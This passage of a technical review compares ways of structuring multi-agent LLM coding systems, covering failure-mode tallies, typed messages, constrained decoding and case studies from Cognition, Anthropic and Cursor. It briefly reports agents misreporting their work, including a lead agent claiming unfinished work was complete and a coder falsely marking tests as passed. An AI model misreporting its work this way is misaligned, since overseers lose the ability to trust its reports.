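At least one of the MetaGPT traces in the Berkeley paper seems to come from this team, since "Alice", the tutorial's coder, appears in the log. In that run, the structure was a fixed order of work with untyped content. A fixed order would be enough to explain the drop in failures, because agents that don't converse can't restart a conversation or argue in circles.

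It would also explain the extra verification failures. The tutorial's tester writes tests, but no role runs them. The reviewer's comment doesn't go back to the coder or the tester, although the tutorial suggests, as an extension, having the tester read it. A wrong function can therefore pass through every stage on time and in the right order. ChatDev has separate stages for reviewing code and testing the program.

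This comparison can't establish that the order of work explains the whole difference between the two frameworks, because their prompts and roles also differ and other MetaGPT runs may have used a different team. It does show that a single total for "failures prevented by structure" would be misleading, because a fixed workflow can sharply reduce one kind of failure while leaving out the step that would have caught another.

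### Which failures software could catch

The table below sorts Cemri and colleagues' failure modes by the kind of software that could catch them. This sorting is original to this report and is based on the definitions of the modes, not on a second reading of the traces. A *workflow rule* is a rule about steps, roles or stopping that the harness enforces.

| Failure mode | Share of labels | What could catch it |
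|---|---|---|
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Schema, in part: a required field left empty |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | Schema, in part: a required field for the information |
| Repeating finished steps | 15.7% | Workflow rule: a record of finished steps |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | Workflow rule: a limit on steps or a fixed end point |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Workflow rule: compulsory tests |
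| Stopping too early | 6.2% | Workflow rule: steps required before finishing |
| Losing the conversation history | 2.8% | Workflow rule: history stored outside the model |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Workflow rule: a record of the current stage |
| Stepping outside a role | 1.5% | Workflow rule: different tools for each role |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | None |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | None |
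| Verifying incorrectly | 9.1% | None |
| Drifting off the task | 7.4% | None |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | None |

Under this sorting, schemas could catch some of the failures behind 7.65% of the labels, and workflow rules could catch some of those behind another 49.0%. The remaining 43.4% have no general remedy of this kind, and sandboxing is not the remedy for any failure mode.

The claim that structure leaves the main failures in place is therefore probably right if "structure" means schemas and sandboxes. The claim is much weaker if structure also includes workflow software that tracks which steps are finished and decides when a job may end, because such software could at least partly address about half of the failure labels.

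The 49.0% is an upper limit, though, and the true figure is probably lower. A step limit stops an agent that is looping, but the task remains unfinished. Required tests may not cover what matters. The figure for schemas is also generous, because an agent can fill a required field with a guess. Albayaydh and colleagues describe research in which models tended to guess missing parameters instead of asking for them.

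"None" is too harsh in some cases, because software can catch a disobeyed specification if someone can write the requirement as a rule, as with the airline agent that needed a "yes" before changing a booking. Albayaydh and colleagues give another example from TravelPlanner, a test in which an itinerary must satisfy many constraints at once. Stronger reasoning models produced acceptable plans about 10% of the time. Combining such models with formal verifiers and critics raised this to about 65% in the best reported set-up. However, those verifiers checked the plan's content, which takes far more work than checking its format, and many tasks have requirements that nobody could write down so exactly.

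*Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed software checks on agents' work, maps some of the same failure modes to remedies and is more optimistic. It too says that required fields can address withheld information. For ignored input, it proposes a check that names and other details stay consistent from one handoff to the next. That check would catch an agent that dropped an order number but miss one that copied the number correctly and disregarded the advice that came with it. *Maat* presents its mapping as conceptual coverage and doesn't claim to solve every mode.

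MAST is also poorly suited to judging whether schemas and sandboxes do what they are designed to do. It has no mode for format errors, so it can't show how often they occurred. Some harnesses may have corrected them before they did any harm, and annotators may have filed others under a different mode. MAST also classifies how runs went wrong without measuring the damage, so these percentages wouldn't show whether a sandbox had saved a database.

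### What happened when the researchers changed the design

Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev without changing its underlying model. The original system succeeded on 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. The researchers first rewrote the prompts that define each role, for example so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it, and success rose to 34.4%. They also tried a new workflow that sent the work back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied the reviews, up to a maximum number of rounds. That version succeeded on 40.6% of the tasks.

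With 32 tasks, these percentages amount to 8, 11 and 13 working programs. A difference of three or five programs could easily be luck, so the experiment is weak evidence for the size of either effect. Neither change involved schemas or containers. The new workflow is a rule about when a job may end, which fits the sorting above, but 19 of the 32 programs still failed under it. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better design helps but simple fixes are not enough.

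One reason is that an approval rule depends on the approver's judgement. In one of the Berkeley traces, ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed review even though it didn't follow the rules of chess. The review looked at the code but didn't check how the game behaved. If the review misses a fault, the harness may get no other warning, since *MAESTRO* found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal.

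Poor verification remained a problem with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents carrying out investigations and compared the runs that failed with those that succeeded. Incorrect verification separated the two more than any other mode:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
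| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of this gap follows from the definition. An agent that finishes with a wrong answer has usually accepted that answer at some point, so annotators will tend to find incorrect verification in failed runs whatever the original mistake was. This bias doesn't affect successful runs. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs included a mistaken check, compared with about one in seven of Gemini 3 Flash's. No schema or sandbox could catch mistaken checks in general, but how often they occur seems to depend a good deal on the model.

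## The case for capable models and light coordination

If the rate of mistaken checks depends so much on the model, a developer may gain more from a better model than from a better harness. Supporters of the third position take this view, arguing that reliability comes mainly from capable models, good tests and few handoffs, and that elaborate structure adds little or even becomes a burden. Some of them would give the whole job to one agent, while others run many agents with very little coordination.

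### One agent with one continuous context

Yan (2025), a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues for a single agent in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In Yan's example, several agents build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent building the background misunderstands its task and produces scenery from Super Mario Bros., the agent building the bird produces one that moves wrongly, and a third agent has to combine the two. Even if the first two agents see the full history of the request, they can still choose clashing visual styles because neither sees what the other is doing.

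Yan concludes that every action carries implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. Typed messages may not help, because an agent that picks a drawing style implicitly is unlikely to report that choice.

Yan's remedy is a single agent that works through the whole task in order, so each step can draw on all the earlier ones. When the history grows too long, a second model compresses it into key events and decisions. Yan admits this compression is hard to get right. It also brings back some of the risk of a handoff, since a summary can drop or weaken a constraint.

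Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give this argument a mathematical form. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team would derive from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much C reveals about Y. The reason is simple. Anyone who has C could write the same messages and answer from those, so the best possible use of C is at least as good as the best possible use of M.

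The inequality concerns the best possible use of a context, but real models overlook things in long contexts. Tran and Kiela accept that a team of agents may do better in that case. The inequality also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C, which is false if several agents search different sources.

In one set of experiments, single agents and five types of multi-agent team had equal budgets of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require linking several facts. The single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. The agents only had to answer questions, so the result may not apply to long coding projects.

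*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on tasks that involve tools, such as web browsing and software engineering, across 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. The effect of using a team ranged from an 80.8% improvement in financial analysis to a 70.0% decline in step-by-step planning. Extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds generally, better models will make teams unnecessary for more and more tasks. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide because the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in performance.

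The same experiments are evidence against light coordination when a developer does use a team of agents. Agents that worked independently, with no check on their results, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator.

Cognition has since partly revised its original advice. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that teams of agents now work if only one agent at a time makes changes and the others contribute advice or criticism. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each change that Devin proposes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. The review agent works best when it does not share the coder's context, which is an exception to Yan's earlier rule that agents should share everything. Yan attributes this to a fresh reviewer having a shorter context and having to reason from the code itself.

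Cognition also sells a team in which several agents do make changes. According to Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), a coordinating agent splits a large job among other Devins, which work in parallel in separate virtual machines. Yan writes that the managers tended to give overly detailed instructions and wrongly assumed they shared information with the agents under them. Better models seem to have made teams more practical for Cognition, but fixing each of these coordination problems still took dedicated work.

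### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In Anthropic's C compiler project of February 2026, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch with almost no coordination. Carlini describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. No agent managed the others, and the agents could not message each other. Each chose its own work, usually the next most obvious problem.

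Every agent worked in its own container, with its own copy of a shared git repository. To keep two agents from doing the same task, Carlini used text files as *locks*. A lock is a marker that reserves something for one user at a time. The procedure was as follows:

1. An agent chooses a task and writes a file named after it, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a folder called `current_tasks`.
2. It sends the file to the shared repository. Git refuses an update from a copy that lacks the latest changes, so if another agent has just claimed the same task, the second agent has to fetch that agent's lock first. It then picks a different task.
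3. The agent does the work, fetches the other agents' changes and merges them with its own.
4. It sends the result to the shared repository and removes the lock.
5. The harness starts a new session in a fresh container, and the cycle repeats.

This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, since each agent could take a different one. The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. That was one giant task that locks couldn't divide among them, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

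Carlini restarted progress with GCC, an established compiler that handles the kernel correctly. Suppose the kernel had 1,000 files. The harness might compile 900 of them, chosen at random, with GCC and the other 100 with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in those 100 files. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of the 100 with GCC to narrow down the fault. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and Carlini needed another technique to find them.

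Better messages between the agents might have stopped them overwriting each other, but all 16 would still have been working on the same bug. The comparison with GCC split that one task into many, which supports the view that good tests matter more than communication. Carlini put most of the effort into the agents' environment, including the tests. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests with stricter enforcement to prevent this. A workflow rule like this could address many of the Berkeley failures.

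The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families and pass 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, and its output runs more slowly than GCC's unoptimised output.

Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't handle any large real program. The improvement with Opus 4.6 suggests that the model mattered a great deal, although Carlini doesn't report keeping the harness the same. The project also didn't include a run with one agent or with a manager, so it shows that light coordination can be enough, but not that it was the best choice.

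The compiler project could also check its output against GCC, a finished program that already gives the right answers. Few projects have such a reference, and the online shop has nothing comparable to show that its new shipping rule is wrong. Yan objects that several large demonstrations, including the compiler, had simple, checkable measures of success that most real software lacks.

### From locks to planners at Cursor

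Cursor, which makes the code editor, also began with agents of equal status. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments from January 2026 in which agents used a shared file to see what others were doing and claim tasks. Agents were supposed to lock the file before changing it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

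Each of Carlini's locks covered one task, so an agent could move on to another task if one was taken. Cursor's lock covered a file that every agent needed. Agents held the lock for too long, did not release it, or failed while holding it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Ordinary software could have prevented that last failure by rejecting changes made without the lock, so that failure was partly due to missing structure.

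Cursor then tried *optimistic concurrency control*, which lets agents edit a file without reserving it. Suppose agents A and B both read version 7. B saves a change, which creates version 8. When A tries to save, the software rejects the change because it is based on version 7, and A has to read the file again. Agents no longer wait for each other, and an agent that crashes can't block the rest.

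This was simpler and more robust, but the project still made little progress. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish. Every update to the file could be valid and current without the important work getting done.

Cursor solved most of the coordination problems by giving agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed the tasks without coordinating with one another, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. With this setup, hundreds of agents spent about a week writing a web browser with more than a million lines of code.

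The next post, *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, February 2026), shows how much trial and error this involved. An early version with roles had to wait for its slowest worker and couldn't adjust its plan mid-cycle. Cursor then combined planning and supervision in one lead agent and dropped the judge. The lead agent began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and claim that unfinished work was complete. Lin attributes these failures to the agent having too many duties.

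In the final design, a main planner can hand part of its job to subplanners, which can divide their parts further. Each worker has its own copy of the code and, when it finishes its task, sends a single report to the planner that requested it. The report covers what the worker did and any concerns, findings and departures from the plan.

Some structure did slow the system down. Cursor had added an *integrator*, an agent that controlled quality and merged everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the system badly, because one typo could halt everything while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggested a final clean-up before release.

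Lin concludes that the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle". This is a reasonable reading of Cursor's experience, but the experiments had no controls. Cursor changed models, prompts and roles along the way, and it used version control throughout. Its remedy for timid agents was also a form of structure, though it assigned responsibilities rather than imposing message schemas. The experience therefore supports light rules for sharing files much more strongly than leaving agents to organise themselves.

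### Two calls against five agents

*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026) makes a direct comparison on a much smaller scale, between a team of five agents and two calls to a model. In the team, one agent restated the problem, and the others planned, solved, checked and judged. In the two-call system, the first call produced an answer and the second checked it. All the systems used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that runs on a personal computer. They were tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

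| System | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 75.0% | 96.3% |
| Five agents, JSON | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| Five agents, plain text | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| Two calls | 86.2% | 66.5% |
| Two calls, with the second usually skipped | not tested | 95.1% |

On GSM8K, two calls beat five agents and used less than a seventh as many tokens as the plain-text team. But the second call contributed little, because the first answer was already right 85.4% of the time and the second call fixed five answers and spoiled one. Since the separate one-call system scored 75.0%, the wording of the first prompt may have mattered more than the number of calls.

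The title's claim fails on HumanEval, where two calls did worse than the plain-text team. The second prompt required the model to write out the final function again, which fixed 4 programs and broke 51. With a prompt that didn't require a rewrite, two calls scored 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for the first call alone.

The poor results with JSON are weak evidence against typed messages. The prompts specified JSON but nothing enforced it, and the small model produced malformed output 30–40% of the time, which the harness passed to the next agent. A harness that rejected invalid messages would not have passed them on, although requiring JSON may have drawbacks too. The JSON team also attempted only 200 of the 500 mathematics problems and 50 of the 164 programming tasks. Prajapati and Mohite limit their advice to small local models, and they expect larger ones to produce valid JSON reliably.

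### Whether better models need less structure

The most useful test of the third position is to remove parts of a harness when a better model arrives. An engineer at Anthropic did this in early 2026 with a team of agents that built applications. A planner turned a short request into a specification, a builder wrote the code, and an evaluator tried the running program. The engineer argues that each part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date.

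Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled, so an earlier harness periodically replaced it with a fresh agent that received a structured handoff. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, and the engineer dropped the replacements. With Opus 4.6, the builder agent no longer needed the harness to divide its work into short stages and worked coherently for more than two hours without them.

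Other parts remained useful. Without the planner, the builder produced applications with fewer features. The evaluator wasted money on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still caught failures on harder ones. In a music program, it found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. Developers give better models harder tasks, so the need for an evaluator may move to those tasks instead of disappearing.

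Opus 4.5 had also built a game-making program both alone and with the full team. The team's run cost more than 20 times as much, but its game was playable, while the lone agent's game didn't respond to the controls. This was only one pair of runs, and the team used far more computation, so its structure may not explain the whole difference.

Cursor ran a better-controlled comparison in July 2026, and the result favours structure. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes the task, in which teams of agents had to recreate the database SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the internet. Cursor ran its old and new harnesses with the same models and time limits, then scored the results on a test suite that the agents didn't know about. After four hours, the new harness scored 73% to 85% across four combinations of models. The old harness scored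 11% to 77%, and Cursor had stopped one of those runs early.

The stopped run, which used Grok 4.5, had accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, while the new harness had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The new harness made agents record design decisions in shared documents, and code that depended on a decision carried a compiler-checked reference to it. The harness also blocked changes to oversized files until another agent split them, and it used several kinds of reviewer.

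Cursor also reversed one of its earlier conclusions. In January, Lin wrote that workers could resolve merge conflicts themselves. By July, Lin reported that they were bad at it, often overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own, and Cursor had assigned conflicts to a neutral agent. The new system could make about 1,000 changes per second at its peak, compared with 1,000 per hour for the browser team, so light coordination that works at one scale may not be enough at a larger one.

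A strong model made up for some of the old harness's weaknesses. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both harnesses eventually passed the whole test suite, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908, a difference the test score doesn't show. Because Cursor changed many things at once, the comparison can't show which of them helped. It also compared two teams of agents, not a team and a single agent, so it doesn't test the single-agent argument.

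Developers still build structure around stronger models. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, used a pre-release version of Fable 5 to translate much of Bun, a set of JavaScript tools, into Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes 64 agents spread over four worktrees, with two adversarial reviews of every change. The agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days without running Rust's build tool. None of the code compiled at first, and Claude needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors.

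## Whether a valid message is a correct message

A message that passes its schema check can still contain a value error, just as code that compiles, like Bun's after its translation, can still do the wrong thing. The case for typed messages depends a good deal on how often valid messages contain such errors. Typed messages are most likely to help when used with constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing an invalid message.

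### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the software picks. The company .txt, which sells a system of this kind, explained the method in a December post on the blog of JSON Schema (2025). It works roughly as follows:

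1. Before the model starts writing, software turns the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules describing every text that the schema would accept.
2. At each step, the software uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens may come next. If the schema says that a user's name is a string, for example, then only tokens that begin a string may follow `{"user": {"name":`.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
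4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the last two steps as a formula. Let P(s) be the model's probability for token s, given everything written so far. The new probability is

P′(s) = P(s) / Z if the grammar allows s, and 0 if it doesn't

where Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

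In the shop example, the right threshold is 50. Suppose that the planner has written `"minimum_order":`, which a whole number must follow, and that only three tokens have any chance of coming next:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"fifty` | 0.5 | no | 0 |
| `500` | 0.3 | yes | 0.6 |
| `50` | 0.2 | yes | 0.4 |

Here Z is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the software always picks the most probable token, the planner writes 500, which is valid but wrong. Without the constraint, the planner would have written "fifty", and the harness would have rejected the message.

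If the software picks at random instead, the constraint doubles both the chance of the right number, from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of a wrong number that the schema check can't catch, from 0.3 to 0.6. The wrong number is still 1.5 times as likely as the right one, because the schema allows both.

A harness that let the planner write freely and retried until the message was valid would get the same odds in this example. With longer messages, the two methods can give different results. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes constrained decoding as myopic, because it checks only whether the next token is allowed and ignores how probable the rest of the message is.

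Suppose the shop's reviewer may return only "accept" or "reject", but its most likely reply is "accept after fixing the test". Without constraints, its reply starts with "accept" 70% of the time but is exactly "accept" only 7% of the time, because it usually continues past that word. The other 30% of the time, it replies exactly "reject". A harness that retried until it got one of the two allowed values would therefore end up with "reject" about 81% of the time (30 out of 37). Constrained decoding instead lets the reviewer start with "accept" 70% of the time and blocks the rest of the sentence, so the change is accepted with the broken test. A third allowed value, such as "accept-with-changes", would avoid this, but the interface's designer would have to anticipate the need for it.

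### What the guarantee covers

If a reply finishes normally, constrained decoding guarantees that it will parse and match the parts of the schema that the decoder enforces. But a reply may not finish normally, and the decoder may not enforce the whole schema.

According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation for Claude, a safety refusal takes precedence over the schema. The response still arrives with the usual success code, so the harness has to check a separate field for the reason the model stopped. A reply that hits its token limit may also break off in the middle of a field. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide lists the same two exceptions, although it tells developers they needn't validate or retry badly formatted responses.

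Decoders also enforce only part of the schema language. Claude's decoder doesn't support minimum and maximum values, limits on string length, or schemas that refer to themselves. The shop's schema requires a positive whole number, but the decoder can enforce only "whole number", so it would allow an order threshold of −50. Most of Anthropic's client libraries delete the unsupported limit from the schema and write it into the field's description. Some of them then check the finished reply against the original schema. A developer who sends an unsupported limit directly gets an error.

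Other products also have gaps in schema support. *LLMStructBench* (2026), a benchmark for data extraction, cites earlier tests in which support for advanced schema features differed substantially between decoding systems. In its December 2025 post, .txt wrote that no system could yet enforce certain rules during generation, such as requiring every item in a list to be different.

When a field allows only certain values, Claude may return one of them with different capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" for "Conversation topic 3", and the API reports no error. A harness that looks for an exact match would not find one.

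Limits on complexity can also lead developers to write worse schemas. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields per request, because each one makes the grammar much larger, and it suggests making fields required and having Claude fill in a default. That is bad advice for a handoff like the flight booking, where the program detected the missing departure airport only because its field was empty. Allowing the field to be "null" would still show that the airport was missing, but Anthropic also allows at most 16 fields with two possible types.

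### How often valid messages are wrong

The University of Waterloo's *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times* reports that the best of 11 models scored about 75% on StructEval, a benchmark of 44 tasks in 18 formats, and that open models scored about 65%. The models did fairly well on text but poorly on images, video and websites.

This figure is weak evidence about messages between agents. The score combines correct syntax with correct content, so it can't show how many valid outputs were wrong. The top score also came from o1-mini, a model from 2024.

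*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether replies matched a schema and whether their values were correct. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the reply with an answer key. On 5,000 questions about encyclopedia passages, GPT-5.4's replies matched the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were right. The most accurate model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of values right. Only 48.6% of GPT-5.4's replies had every value right. Errors add up across fields. If each field had an independent 82.5% chance of being right, a message with four fields would be entirely right only 46% of the time.

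Many of these errors would be hard to notice. In a transcript of a meeting about a new product, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but one model returned "25 to 35". The best model got only 23.7% of values right on such transcripts, which are long and have several speakers.

The scoring makes the models look worse than they are. It gives no credit for "United States" where the key has "American", or for a correct list in the wrong order. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scored 88.7% on the encyclopedia questions. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning where they could. They estimate that about 3% of the text records still contained errors after review. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), published a month earlier, found major errors in the answer keys of every existing dataset it examined. The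 exact error rate is therefore uncertain, but a 3% error in the key is too small to explain a gap of 17 points.

In the main test, the models had the schema only in their prompts. Singh and colleagues also tried enforcing it, with three models and 115 meeting transcripts. The benchmark gives an invalid reply zero, so dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid replies gives a rough estimate of how accurate the valid replies were:

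| Model | Valid replies, prompt only → enforced | Correct values, all replies | Correct values, valid replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Enforcement made many of the two Gemini models' invalid replies valid, which slightly raised the models' overall scores. The last column hardly changes because the newly valid replies were about as accurate as those that were already valid, so most of their values were wrong.

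GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid replies with enforcement than without it, which couldn't happen if enforcement made every reply valid. Singh and colleagues don't explain this result. One possible cause is truncation, since they limited replies to 2,048 tokens.

The same gap appears when models choose tools. In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) gave 14 models messages addressed to a music venue or a mental health service. Each model had to select exactly the tools the message called for, such as a list of upcoming events or a transfer to a human. Two models almost never produced a valid structured call. Among the other 12, only about 3% of structured trials ended in an error, but accuracy ranged from 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 82.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tools took no arguments, so in the remaining failures the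 models made valid calls to the wrong tools or left out tools they needed.

### Typed messages between agents

These benchmarks test one model at a time. Prakash (2026), in *LDP*, compared message formats for delegating work to another agent. LDP is a protocol that lets agents send each other *semantic frames*, which are JSON messages with typed fields for the kind of task, the instruction and the expected form of the answer. Prakash tested each format on 20 tasks, such as passing on a line of reasoning or asking for a check, and a judge model scored the results from 1 to 10:

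| Format | Tokens | Quality | Information preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1,215 | 5.54 | 5.85 |
| JSON in the style of Agent2Agent | 1,128 | 5.47 | 5.75 |
| Semantic frame | 765 | 5.70 | 5.50 |

Semantic frames used 37% fewer tokens than plain text, a statistically significant difference, because they replaced sentences with fields. JSON alone saved only 7% because it put the same wordy text inside a JSON structure.

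The difference in quality was not statistically significant (p = 0.96), but that doesn't establish that the formats are equally good. Scores varied so much from task to task, with standard deviations of 4.05 for text and 2.93 for frames, that 20 tasks couldn't reliably reveal a difference of even two points. The experiment also used only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and one judge. It is good evidence that typed messages can use fewer resources, but it doesn't show whether they make the work better or worse.

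LDP falls back to plain text when a frame fails its schema check. The agents can keep communicating, but a receiver cannot rely on getting the schema's fields. Developers who want that guarantee would have to turn the fallback off.

Prakash also tested whether confidence and verification information helps an agent combine three other agents' opinions into one answer. The combined answers scored 7.85 without this information and 7.65 when each opinion came with an accurate confidence score and a record of whether anyone had verified it. Prakash then gave one opinion a false confidence of 0.99 and marked it as verified. The score fell to 6.85 because the combining agent gave that opinion too much weight.

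With only 15 tasks, this drop could be due to chance. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could make false completions like the shop coder's `"tests_passed": true` more damaging, since a receiver may accept a claim in a structured field more readily than the same claim in a sentence. A harness can avoid this by running the checks and filling in such fields itself.

### Whether a fixed format makes models less accurate

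Some researchers think that enforcing a schema makes the content itself worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely*, reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, writing for .txt, which has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo summarizes Kurt's argument that the losses came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of a second model to extract answers from free text. Castillo found this convincing but still argued that structured outputs can hurt performance. The models in that exchange are long obsolete, but newer studies also struggle to separate the effect of a format from the effect of a bad test.

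Somma and colleagues' comparison has this problem. They ran each model with ordinary structured tool calls and again with tools described in natural language. Natural language was more accurate overall, at 62.3% against 47.4%, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Structured calls | Natural language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (partial data) | 82.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 80.3% | 81.9% |
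| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.8% | 61.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL (partial data) | 0% | 33.8% |

GPT-5 did about equally well with or without structured calls, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 33.7 points better with them. Mistral 7B and Qwen3-VL scored far lower with them because they could hardly ever write a valid call. These two models caused 627 of the 755 errors in the structured trials.

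Those 627 errors were mostly invalid JSON, which constrained decoding prevents. They are a reason to enforce the format properly or choose another model, but they don't show that a fixed format harms reasoning. We don't know whether the two models would have picked the right tools under constrained decoding. Across the other 12 models, natural language was ahead by a simple average of about 8.5 points.

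Some of that remaining gap could be due to worse reasoning, but the two versions asked for different things. The natural-language version had the model write out its reasoning, then answer YES or NO for every tool on the list. A program then extracted the answers by matching a fixed pattern, so this format was also structured, and quite strict. The structured version supplied the tools as function definitions, without the checklist. A fairer test would have used a schema with a field for reasoning and a true-or-false field for every tool. Somma and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4's very low score is due to the software connecting it to the test.

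Lee and colleagues separated the possible causes more carefully. They gave models the same problems in mathematics, science and logic under three conditions: with no required format, with a prompt asking for a format such as JSON or XML, and with the same kind of prompt plus constrained decoding. For six open models, the averages were:

| Condition | Valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
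| No required format | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format in the prompt lowered the score by 4.2 points, and enforcing it during decoding lowered it by another 1.6, so most of the loss came from the prompt. One reason seems to be that models reason less when they have to follow a format. The structured answer was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases, and right answers turned wrong most often when the length changed a lot. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) similarly suggests that small models may need to write out partial results, while a rigid schema leaves them only fields designed for software.

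Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better on average when asked for a format, so the loss is not inevitable. Because all three are small or fast versions within their families, larger current models probably don't lose much either, although Lee and colleagues didn't test any.

Training on one format may not carry over to another. Enforcing JSON didn't reduce GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points with enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which fit the required format but don't answer the question. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models without any chat training ran agent tasks most stably in a mixture of Markdown and XML, and less stably in pure JSON.

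Nguyen and colleagues go further than Lee and colleagues and prove that constrained decoding can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. Let P(correct) be the chance that the model writes the correct answer without a constraint. With the constraint, the chance becomes

P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step of writing the correct answer. No Z can be greater than 1, so the result is at least as large as P(correct). In the shop example, it is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

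The proof assumes that the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same, and that the schema allows the correct answer. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. This scoring largely explains why Nguyen and colleagues found gains from enforcement in their experiments while Lee and colleagues, who tried to recover answers from badly formatted replies, found a small loss. The stricter scoring is more realistic for a harness that rejects every invalid message. But the proof compares constrained decoding with a single unconstrained attempt, and many harnesses retry. If "reject" was the right verdict in the reviewer example, retrying would return it 81% of the time and constrained decoding only 30%.

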